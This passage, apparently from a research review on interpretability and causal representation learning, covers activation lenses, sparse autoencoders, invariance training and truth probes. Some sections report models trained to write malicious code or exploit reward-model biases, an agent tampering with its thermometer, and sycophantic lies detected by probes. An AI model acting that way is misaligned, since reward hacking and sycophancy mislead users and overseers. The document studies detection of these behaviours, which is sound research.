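the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations on the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average over 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects a general readiness to say a word and not its role in one sentence. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary.

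When a model is asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, the "spider" direction is active in its middle layers, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the replacement in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

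The same swap can change the model's answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

They compare these concepts to a global workspace, the neuroscientific idea that the brain makes a few contents at a time available to many separate processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists whose questions influenced the report, describe the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as a "reportable subframe" within a band of intermediate layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic.

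The finding resembles Bengio's earlier proposal that attention selects a few verbalizable concepts at a time. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The method looks only for directions tied to single tokens, so it is expected that they correspond to words. The extent to which reasoning depends on them is better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of unstated intermediate reasoning steps without using the lens and split each into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the word directions from changing in response.

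However, some high-level variables affect the model's output without being in this verbal format. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed these answers to French and Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. It also broke lines at about the right width without any number words appearing in the lens, though they did appear when it was asked for the line's length. This is consistent with Goyal and Bengio's concession that people can't put everything they know into words. The results support the claim that a model depends on verbalizable concepts when it has to report information or use it in a new way, which is narrower than the claim that high-level variables are nameable.

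### Plans and intentions

One experiment comes close to changing an intention. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". Before it wrote the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the line ended in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned last word had also influenced the word before it.

This is an intention in Bengio's looser sense, a future action that guides present ones. It is unclear whether it also meets Ward and colleagues' definition. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the model would still choose "coming" if "fight" were certain to follow anyway.

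The lens also showed possible signs of undesirable aims. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In one trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored its answers, it showed "reward" and "bias". Like a probe, the lens only reads a model's internal state, and the researchers already knew what the models had been trained to do. The word "trick" might also appear because a model recognizes a trick without intending one.

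An intervention gives stronger evidence that such concepts affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. After the training, concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

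The swaps identify causes of the model's answers, which aren't necessarily causes in the world. For example, calling a spider an ant doesn't change how many legs it has.

Even a model that represents real causes could be hard to test this way. Suppose a model has learned how the lamp, the person's goal and the cup are related, and has an internal variable for "the cup has moved". Setting that variable resembles adding "the cup has moved" to the model's input. The model should then raise the probability that the lamp is on, even though moving the cup doesn't switch on the lamp. The probability shouldn't change if the input included the fact that a visitor had dragged the cup. To show that the model represents the direction of the causal arrow, researchers would have to find separate representations of "the cup moved" and "a visitor moved the cup", and show that they affect its predictions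 about the lamp differently.

### Why sparse features are not a unique list

Probes and causal models both begin with a variable somebody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to search without such a list. They approximate a network's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and each strength fᵢ is zero or positive. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but only a few are active for any given token. A typical training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

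Sparsity doesn't always favour the variables a person would choose. Suppose a network represents a red cup as the sum of a "red" direction and a "cup" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Describing the cup takes a total strength of 2 with two separate features, but only √2, or about 1.41, with a single "red cup" feature, so the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty. Ten colours and ten kinds of object would need 20 separate features or 100 combined ones. A small autoencoder might therefore learn separate features for colours and objects, while a large one might learn combined features such as "red cup" and "blue lamp".

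Leask and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in real models. Larger autoencoders learned features absent from smaller ones, and many of their features could be broken down further. One for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained autoencoders, changing only the random seed. For one with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred. This resembles the 12,000-model experiment, in which chance mattered as much as the choice of method.

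Several different lists of features may describe the same activations well. The features can still be useful, but a feature's appearance in one list is weak evidence that the network uses it as a unit. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of sparse-autoencoder features lined up with their word directions, and that the others mostly tracked grammar and similar properties.

Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried to restore identifiability with sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from changes, as do methods that use pairs of camera frames. The input is the difference between a model's activations for two related texts. If one text mentions a red cup and the other a blue cup, "cup" cancels and only the change of colour remains. Assuming that the model represents concepts linearly, Joshi and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied pairs determine the concepts up to order and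 scale, even when several unknown concepts change at once. But somebody has to find suitable pairs, and the method cannot find concepts that never change between paired texts.

### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter and colleagues raise a more basic objection to matching networks with causal models. They prove that if the alignment map φ can be any invertible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. They mainly assume that different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input. They also assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible answer, and that the network performs the task correctly and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

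If the activations still determine the whole input, a complicated enough φ can compute the algorithm's variable from them by itself. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that make the network give the required answer. The match then reflects φ's computation, and the network need not contain the algorithm.

In practice, too, flexible maps can match an algorithm to networks that can't do the task. In one test, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that fail the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match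 only on the largest model, after it had finished training.

The theorem doesn't hold if only linear maps are allowed, but there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem only proves that a map exists, and that such a map might be an extreme case of overfitting. But they scored their learned maps on examples held back from training, so some of the spurious matches do generalize, at least to similar sentences. For one algorithm in a different task, though, even the flexible maps did no better than about 50%.

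Researchers can also test the same map on a network with random weights and distrust the match if it is equally good there. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory, such as rules about syntax or word formation, to restrict the maps in advance so that claims about a network can be disproved.

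The objection only slightly weakens the evidence from the lookback experiments. Prakash and colleagues copied whole activation vectors from one story to another, so no learned map could have computed the pointer. When they narrowed the search to part of a vector, they used linear components. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is also a linear operation, and its directions come from averages over unrelated prompts.

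Even if an algorithm matches a network, others may match it equally well, and researchers can only test the ones they think of. Saulus and colleagues note that people can propose the steps for adding two-digit numbers because they know how to add, but they have no such steps to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

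## What it means for a variable to keep its meaning

A network's internal variable for the lamp may stand for something else once the room or the camera changes. Bengio claimed in 2019 that the meanings of high-level variables stay stable when the distribution changes. This claim is hard to test as stated, because a distribution can change in several ways, and "meaning" could refer to what a variable stands for, to the encoder that computes it, or to its causes and effects.

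### A definition

A learned variable keeps its meaning across two settings if each of its values stands for the same state of the same thing in both. In the identifiability formula given earlier, Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)), this means that π(j) and ψⱼ are the same in the two settings. For example, an output that is 1 when the lamp is on in one setting must also be 1 when the lamp is on in the other, rather than switching to 0 or tracking the cup instead.

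Under this definition, the lamp variable can keep its meaning even if the lamp is on more or less often, or if its causes and effects change. The encoder can change too, and sometimes it has to for the variable to keep its meaning.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | On the table | Consequence for the encoder | Consequence for the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a variable takes each value | In winter the lamp is on 90% of the time instead of 50% | Ambiguous frames need a new reading | One number changes |
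| A mechanism between variables | A new switch lets a person who wants the cup turn on the lamp first | Ambiguous frames need a new reading | The lamp's line changes |
| The decoder | A new camera films from the opposite wall | Most frames need a new reading | None |
| The set of variables | An unknown device under the table sometimes pulls the cup | It needs a new output | It needs a new variable and a new arrow |

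The new switch replaces the line L := U₁ with L := max(U₁, W), but "on" still means the same thing. The lamp is then on 60% of the time, and the cup moves in 20% of cases instead of 15%, because the lamp is always on when a person wants the cup. When the cup has moved, the probability that the lamp was on is now 1 instead of two thirds.

The new camera affects none of these numbers. But a cup sliding towards the person used to move up the frame and now moves down it, so the old encoder represents it as moving away. With the unknown device, the cup moves although nobody wants it, and the old model gives that event a probability of zero.

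### Goyal and Bengio's argument

Goyal and Bengio give three reasons to expect a variable to keep its meaning. First, interventions change high-level variables or mechanisms, both of which lie above the encoder, so the encoder can stay fixed. Second, a learner can spend a lifetime learning the stable parts of its knowledge, or several lifetimes if a culture passes knowledge down, and has to learn quickly only the parts that change. Third, a learner can add a new concept without disturbing the old ones.

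The first premise holds for the winter lamp and the new switch but not for the new camera. The decoder can also change by accident, for example when the lens gets smeared. One reply is to treat the camera's position as another high-level variable, so that moving the camera becomes an intervention. An encoder trained with many camera positions could then stay fixed, at least for positions like those in its training data. The evidence from the brain is weaker than it looks, because Goyal and Bengio contrast the stable early visual cortex with high-level concepts such as new visual categories. This supports stability in the lower half of the encoder, but the claim about meaning concerns the top.

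Goyal and Bengio compare the two speeds of learning to meta-learning, in which a slow outer loop learns what many tasks have in common and a fast inner loop adapts to each task. When a visitor holds the cup still, for example, the arrows into the cup briefly stop applying. The learner should note a temporary exception and keep the arrows.

However, the learner has to identify which part has changed. Suppose the new camera makes every frame darker. The slow encoder outputs "off" more often, and the fast part soon learns that the lamp is rarely on. The model fits the new frames better than before, but "on" now means something like "lamp on and curtains open". The learner has mistaken a change in the decoder for a change in how people use the lamp. Fast adaptation isn't a reliable sign of the right structure either, since Le Priol and colleagues found that a model with its causal arrow reversed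 can adapt faster when the effect changes.

As for new concepts, Goyal and Bengio observe that people can learn one from a single example or definition if it combines concepts they already have, while a wholly new kind of object takes longer. Suppose the device under the table turns out to be a magnet, and M is 1 when it is on. The cup's line becomes

C := 30 × max(M, W × max(L, U₃)).

The encoder's output for the cup can stay the same even though the cup's mechanism now includes another cause. The premise is therefore right about what variables mean but too strong about the rest of what the learner knows. A variable can also stop being useful without changing its meaning. In the cholesterol example, learning about HDL and LDL doesn't change the definition of total cholesterol, but we can no longer use total cholesterol to predict how a diet will affect the heart.

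### The same decoder, a different best encoder

Even when a change happens above the encoder, the best encoder may be different afterwards. Suppose that at dusk an ambiguous frame has probability 0.3 when the lamp is on and 0.6 when it is off. If the lamp is on half of the time, Bayes' rule gives

P(on | frame) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.33.

If the lamp is on 90% of the time, the same frame gives

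P(on | frame) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.82.

The best guess switches from "off" to "on", even though the decoder and the meaning of "on" haven't changed. An encoder trained in the first house and then frozen would still output 0.33 in the second. Goyal and Bengio's first premise is true here, but their conclusion doesn't follow from it.

The problem disappears if every frame shows beyond doubt whether the lamp is on, because the probability that it is on is then either 0 or 1, regardless of how the lamp usually behaves. Many identifiability theorems assume this.

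A natural fix is to split the encoder in two. A fixed part outputs the ratio 0.3/0.6, or one half, and a quickly learned part supplies the odds that the lamp was on before the frame arrived. Multiplying the odds by the ratio turns even odds into 0.5 to 1, a probability of 0.33, and odds of 9 to 1 into 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. This split fits the idea of two speeds fairly well.

However, the ratio for a single variable isn't always stable. With the lamp on, the 0.3 might be an average of 0.15 when the cup is in its usual place and 0.9 when the person has pulled it closer. In the original model the person wants the cup 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.3. If the thirstier person, who wants the cup 60% of the time, takes the chair, the average becomes 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.6. If the figure with the lamp off stays at 0.6 wherever the cup is, the frame now carries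 no information about the lamp. The stable quantity is the probability of the frame given all the variables together, which is the decoder. To read any one variable from a frame, the learner has to combine the decoder with its current causal model.

The agent may also not know which house it is in. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats shifts as interventions and has the agent maintain a joint belief about the state of the world and the setting. If both houses are equally likely beforehand, then after the agent sees the dusk frame, there is a 54% chance that the lamp is on and a 58% chance that this is the first house. The paper also proves that, for plans of limited length, the value of the best plan remains piecewise linear and convex in the belief, a property that standard planning methods rely on.

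### Two correct encoders that disagree

Identifiability theorems guarantee recovery of the true variables only up to order and relabelling. Two encoders trained separately in two houses can therefore both be correct and still give different outputs for the same state. One encoder might output 1 when the lamp is on, and the other might output 0. A rule such as "if the first output is 1, reach for the cup" would then work in one house and fail in the other.

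Comparing the encoders' output statistics may not reveal the mismatch. Suppose the lamp is on 30% of the time in the first house and 70% of the time in the second. If the first encoder outputs 1 for "on" and the second outputs 1 for "off", both output 1 in 30% of frames, even though the value has opposite meanings in the two houses.

Identifiability still helps a great deal, because a few shared frames can then be enough to align the two encoders. If both are given the same frame with the lamp on, the reversal is obvious. For a continuous variable such as the cup's position, it takes enough frames to work out how one scale converts into the other. Without identifiability, each encoder might have learned its own mixtures of lamp and cup, and relabelling single outputs could not align them.

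Another option is to train one encoder on data from both houses, as the methods that compare sets of interventional data do. The variables then have the same order and the same relabelling in both houses. The guarantee extends to a third house only if the decoder is the same there and the frames stay within the range of the training frames.

### What good performance under shifts requires

It seems plausible that an agent must know how the world works to do well under many different shifts. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The paper models the world as a set of variables with a causal graph, plus one decision and one utility. The agent learns which shift has occurred and chooses a policy in response. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

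The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v). Examples are forcing the lamp off and moving every object ten centimetres to the left. Random mixtures of local interventions also count.

For almost all such decision problems, the best policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

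The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a robot earns a point for guessing correctly whether the cup will move, and somebody makes sure that the person wants the cup. With the lamp on, the cup is certain to move. If a visitor holds it still with probability q, the robot should keep guessing "moves" until q reaches 0.5. With the lamp off, the cup moves half the time, so the robot should guess "stays" for any q above zero. An observer who sees only the guesses can use these two switching points to calculate that the cup moves with probability 1 when the lamp is on and 0.5 when it is off, and so discover that the lamp affects the cup.

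"Almost all" leaves out finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the utility and never its average. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. The second assumption holds when an agent is only guessing, but not for most things a robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

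Richens and Everitt's example of a classifier applies to the dusk frame. The change from 0.33 to 0.82 was right because the lamp causes the frame, so the probability of the frame given the lamp stayed the same. But if a light sensor in the camera controlled the lamp, the frame would cause the lamp, and the probability of "on" given this frame would stay at 0.33 however common such frames became. Data from the first house alone can fit either causal direction, so adapting well implicitly involves discovering which one is correct.

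### Why the theorem presupposes the variables

In the guessing game, the observer had to know that there was a lamp to switch and a cup to hold. Richens and Everitt likewise assume that the set of variables and the utility function are known when they recover the causal model. They also exclude shifts that change the set of variables, because these aren't interventions. If someone defined the interventions on mixtures of lamp and cup, and an agent coped with all of those too, the same procedure would return a causal model of the mixtures.

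The theorem is also about behaviour, so an enormous table listing a policy for every shift would satisfy it without containing an output for the lamp. Richens and Everitt argue that their result justifies causal representation learning. It strongly supports the idea that robust agents need causal knowledge about given variables, but gives much weaker support to the idea that they must find those variables or encode them with stable meanings.

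Telling the agent which shift has occurred is less of a weakness than it seems. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with an unknown shift is harder, so it can't require less knowledge. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to work out the setting for themselves. Suppose two houses have identical pairs of switches, but the left switch works the lamp in one house and the right switch in the other. A robot in front of the switches sees the same thing in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that if it does nearly as well as possible in both houses, its memory must differ between them at that moment, by a total variation distance of at least

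1 − η₁ − η₂, with η = ε / (ρ × γᵗ × gap).

Here ε is the most value the robot loses overall, ρ is the minimum probability that a good policy reaches the switches, γᵗ is the discount by the time it gets there, and the gap is the value lost by pressing the wrong switch. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.9, γᵗ = 0.9 and a gap of 1 in both houses, the distance is at least 0.75. Someone who could read the robot's memory could then name the correct house about 88% of the time. A second theorem shows that if the memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of one-step test goals, we can use it to decode roughly what each action does in the current state.

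### When the old variable has no counterpart

Stable meaning, as defined above, requires the true variable to exist in both settings. But a learner may find that a better model of the world doesn't contain its old variable. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers how this affects an agent's goals. In his example, an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious how to evaluate its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

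Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build the agent care about the room, and because the agent might tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes a translation φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, he also learns a translation in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can replace the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match.

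De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle cell was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its value of 1, and every other cell got 0.

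If the agent had wanted the old third cell instead, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so a yes-or-no concept could now take values in between.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, so it doesn't cover the new camera. He lists replaced sensors among the open problems.

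Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables are safe to rely on before a crisis happens. They consider two learners that make the same predictions about two pieces of data but may explain them with different hidden variables. The first learner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second has chosen, if and only if the two pieces of data are independent given the first learner's variable and each piece alone determines it.

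The lamp meets both conditions if the left and right halves of a frame each show whether it is on and have nothing else in common. Any other learner's variable must then contain everything the halves share, including the lamp's state. The second condition is necessary because another learner might use either half as its variable. An arm reaching across the whole frame would violate the first condition, though the theorem tolerates small violations.

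Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, well-separated regions have the same temperature and are otherwise independent. A quantum model that makes the same predictions about those regions must still determine the temperature, even if atoms don't appear in it. This partly resolves de Blanc's example. But people usually adopt a new theory because its predictions differ somewhere, and the guarantee covers only the observations on which the two theories agree. If both learners' variables meet the conditions, each determines the other, but only up to relabelling.

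Some concepts don't survive in any useful form. Suppose the people in the house had blamed a ghost for the moving cup before anyone found the magnet. De Blanc's method would probably translate "magnet on" into "ghost present", since both predict the same movements and φ has to map every new state to some mixture of old ones, even when none corresponds. The translation would be good enough for predicting the cup, but it wouldn't help a robot instructed to please the ghost.

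## How stable learned variables are when the data change

A ghost is an extreme case. More often, the true variable still exists in the new data but a score drops, and the drop alone doesn't show what went wrong. For example, a probe that reads "lamp on" from a network's activations might be right for 95% of frames from one room and 60% from another. The network may still represent the lamp in a way that the old probe misreads, or it may have stopped representing the lamp.

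Training a second probe on labelled frames from the new room helps distinguish these cases. If it reaches 95%, the information is still there and the first probe no longer decodes it correctly. If it also stays near 60%, the network has lost the information or stores it in a form that such a probe can't decode. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the network uses the information.

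### Correlated factors

Tall people usually have long feet, so an encoder trained on photographs of people may learn a single "size" variable for height and foot length. Träuble, Creager and colleagues tested 4,260 models for this kind of mixing in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). They used simple images with known factors and correlated one pair of them, such as object size and camera angle. Most of the models used the six autoencoder methods from the 12,000-model experiment.

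One study scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the encoder's outputs. In rendered scenes where two factors were strongly correlated, that pair scored 0.38, while the typical uncorrelated pair scored 0.09. Without the correlation, the same pair scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16).

The mixtures resembled u and v from the dimmer example. One output tracked the direction in which size and angle rose together, and another tracked the direction at right angles to it. These methods assume that outputs are independent, so a model with separate outputs for size and angle would give some probability to combinations that the data never contain. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model can match the data's probabilities exactly only if it mixes the correlated factors.

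Yet the mixed variables could keep their meaning when the data changed. One model, chosen because it separated the other factors well, had two outputs that mixed size and angle instead of separating them. It still correctly redrew images with combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training, and the two outputs placed these images where the pattern of the training images would have continued.

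The learned variables also still contained the information about size and angle. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled images lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the correlation was also present in the pairs.

Learned variables can mix several factors even when the training data are labelled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that ordinary training on labels can fail when the factors are correlated and the data are noisy, and that forcing the outputs to be independent also fails. Its alternative method lets the outputs be correlated only as much as the true factors are, and the resulting variables still worked when the correlation changed.

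### Unseen values and combinations

A harder test is to withhold whole ranges of values. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods. Some methods tried to separate factors without labels or from pairs of images. Others learned from labels, some after pretraining on large photo collections. Each model was trained on about 30% of a dataset. The test images had new combinations of familiar values, values between familiar ones, or values beyond the training range. The decoder that produced images from the factors stayed the same.

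Accuracy generally fell, and it fell most on real photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. The main exception was a set of rendered rooms, where new combinations of factors and values between those seen in training lowered accuracy only slightly. For values beyond the training range, the models' estimates were too close to the training average. For example, an encoder trained on cups up to 20 centimetres from the table's edge would tend to estimate that a cup at 40 centimetres was less than 20 centimetres away. When only one factor had a new value, the models still estimated the others almost as accurately as before.

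For the methods that learned without labels, Schott and colleagues had trained a small network to read the factors from the frozen encoder's outputs. They also tested this network with a perfect encoder, whose outputs matched the true factors except possibly in order and sign, and it achieved an R² of at least 0.99 on the new values. The network therefore worked on new values, and the errors arose because the learned encoder's outputs no longer tracked those values.

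Among the methods designed to separate factors, better separation tended to go with better generalisation (a correlation of 0.63, though it varied between datasets). But these methods did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels, although the comparison is a little unfair because the labels gave those networks more information during training.

Schott and colleagues describe an earlier study by Montero and colleagues (2021), in which the decoders of such models had limited success at drawing unseen values and combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship between separation and generalisation to new combinations unclear. It cites a 2024 result by Montero and colleagues in which models separated the factors well but failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. For example, turning a mug changes its outline because of the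 handle, while turning a round bowl changes almost nothing. A decoder trained only on images of turned bowls would therefore have learned little about how to draw a turned mug.

### Changes to one object or to the whole scene

When each object has its own slot, a change to one object should have little effect on how the others are represented. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) tested this by giving one object an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. The models still separated the objects about as well, and a separate model could still predict the familiar objects' properties from the slots. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), which includes the same study, adds that results varied greatly between models under less structured changes to the whole scene, such as cropping, occlusion and extra objects.

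If a reader gets the colour of a purple cup wrong, the slot may have lost the colour, or the reader may never have learned "purple". We could find out which by retraining only the reader on some labelled purple cups.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared one object-centric method, based on slots, with several that describe the image as a whole. In simulated robot tasks with varying objects, positions and backgrounds, the whole-image methods were prone to fail in complex scenes, and the object-centric method did better. This supports representing scenes as objects, at least in simulation. But a robot can succeed at a task even if its variables have changed meaning, so these results are only indirect evidence that the meanings are stable.

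### Training for invariance

Another approach is to make stability part of the training objective. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It uses data from several environments, such as different rooms, and looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is the best possible in all of them:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(· ∘ Φ) in every environment e.

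Suppose a network has to tell whether a lamp is on, and it is trained on data from two rooms. The bulb's glow gives the right answer 75% of the time in every room, while closed curtains correctly indicate a lit lamp 90% of the time in one room and 80% in the other. Ordinary training would rely mainly on the curtains, and the network would then do badly in a third room where they are right only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the glow and rejects the curtains, because their reliability differs between the two training rooms and no single classifier based on them is best in both.

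Two rooms may not be enough, however. Suppose a radio is also misleading, and is right 80% of the time in the first room and 90% in the second. Suppose also that the lamp is on half the time, and that the curtains and radio err independently. In both rooms, the lamp is then on 97% of the time when both signs point to "on" and 50% of the time when they disagree. The number of signs pointing to "on" therefore passes IRM's test. A classifier that used this number, with the glow to break ties, would be right 91.5% of the time in both training rooms, but only 14.5% of the time in a third room where each sign is right 10% of the time.

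Rosenfeld and colleagues proved general versions of this failure in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their linear model, IRM can use misleading features unless the training environments outnumber them. In their nonlinear model, a representation can look almost invariant in training but still behave like an ordinarily trained one in a new environment that is different enough.

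The constraint is also hard to impose in practice, so a common version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1.

In the practical version of IRM, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single multiplier. The penalty is zero if rescaling the prediction wouldn't improve it in any environment. This is weaker than the original condition, since a different classifier might still do better in one of the rooms. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that this version can miss the intended invariance even in simple problems like those that motivated IRM, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which samples were drawn.

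*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compared several methods on two versions of a task with coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better. The oracle is the reference model for each task.

| Method | First version, training | First version, test | Second version, training | Second version, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
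| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A model that gives every image a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. It satisfies IRMv1's penalty perfectly, because rescaling an output of zero changes nothing, but it has learned nothing about the digits. The paper's own variant, MRI-v1, came much closer to the oracle. Although the problems are small and the results are several years old, these results make IRMv1 a poor default. The aim of invariance may still be sound.

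Even a successful IRM model needn't contain separate variables for the lamp and the cup, because its representation only has to support the same classifier in every environment. A simpler way to seek invariance is to train on many kinds of data at once. Researchers have tried this with probes in language models.

### Probes for truth

Researchers often score a probe for truth by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

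Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on early layers could tell almost perfectly whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. These probes had learned a mixture of whether the sentence was true and whether it was negated. Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

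Probes also did poorly on harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe failed to extract it. By contrast, on arithmetic with three operations, when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on that task scored only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer, or may have represented it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

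The same kind of prompt also changed the probes for simple facts. Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the new truth directions almost perpendicular to the old ones in many layers. But two probes at a large angle to each other can still give nearly the same readings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes across many tasks and found that the ordinary measure of angle explained only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98%.

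Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. A probe trained on any of these types worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on sycophantic lies scored above 0.95 on new examples of them, and a single probe trained on all the types did well on each. This is evidence that the model contained the relevant information but the first probes failed to read it.

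It is less clear whether the model uses the shared direction. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model along truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened this preference on average, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it. A direction can therefore indicate truth reliably across topics without controlling the model's answer.

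### Probes for deception and intention

A deception probe can seem stable across topics because it detects something else the lies have in common. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the probe may have detected that rather than deception. Training on one format of deception and testing on another would help show which it detected.

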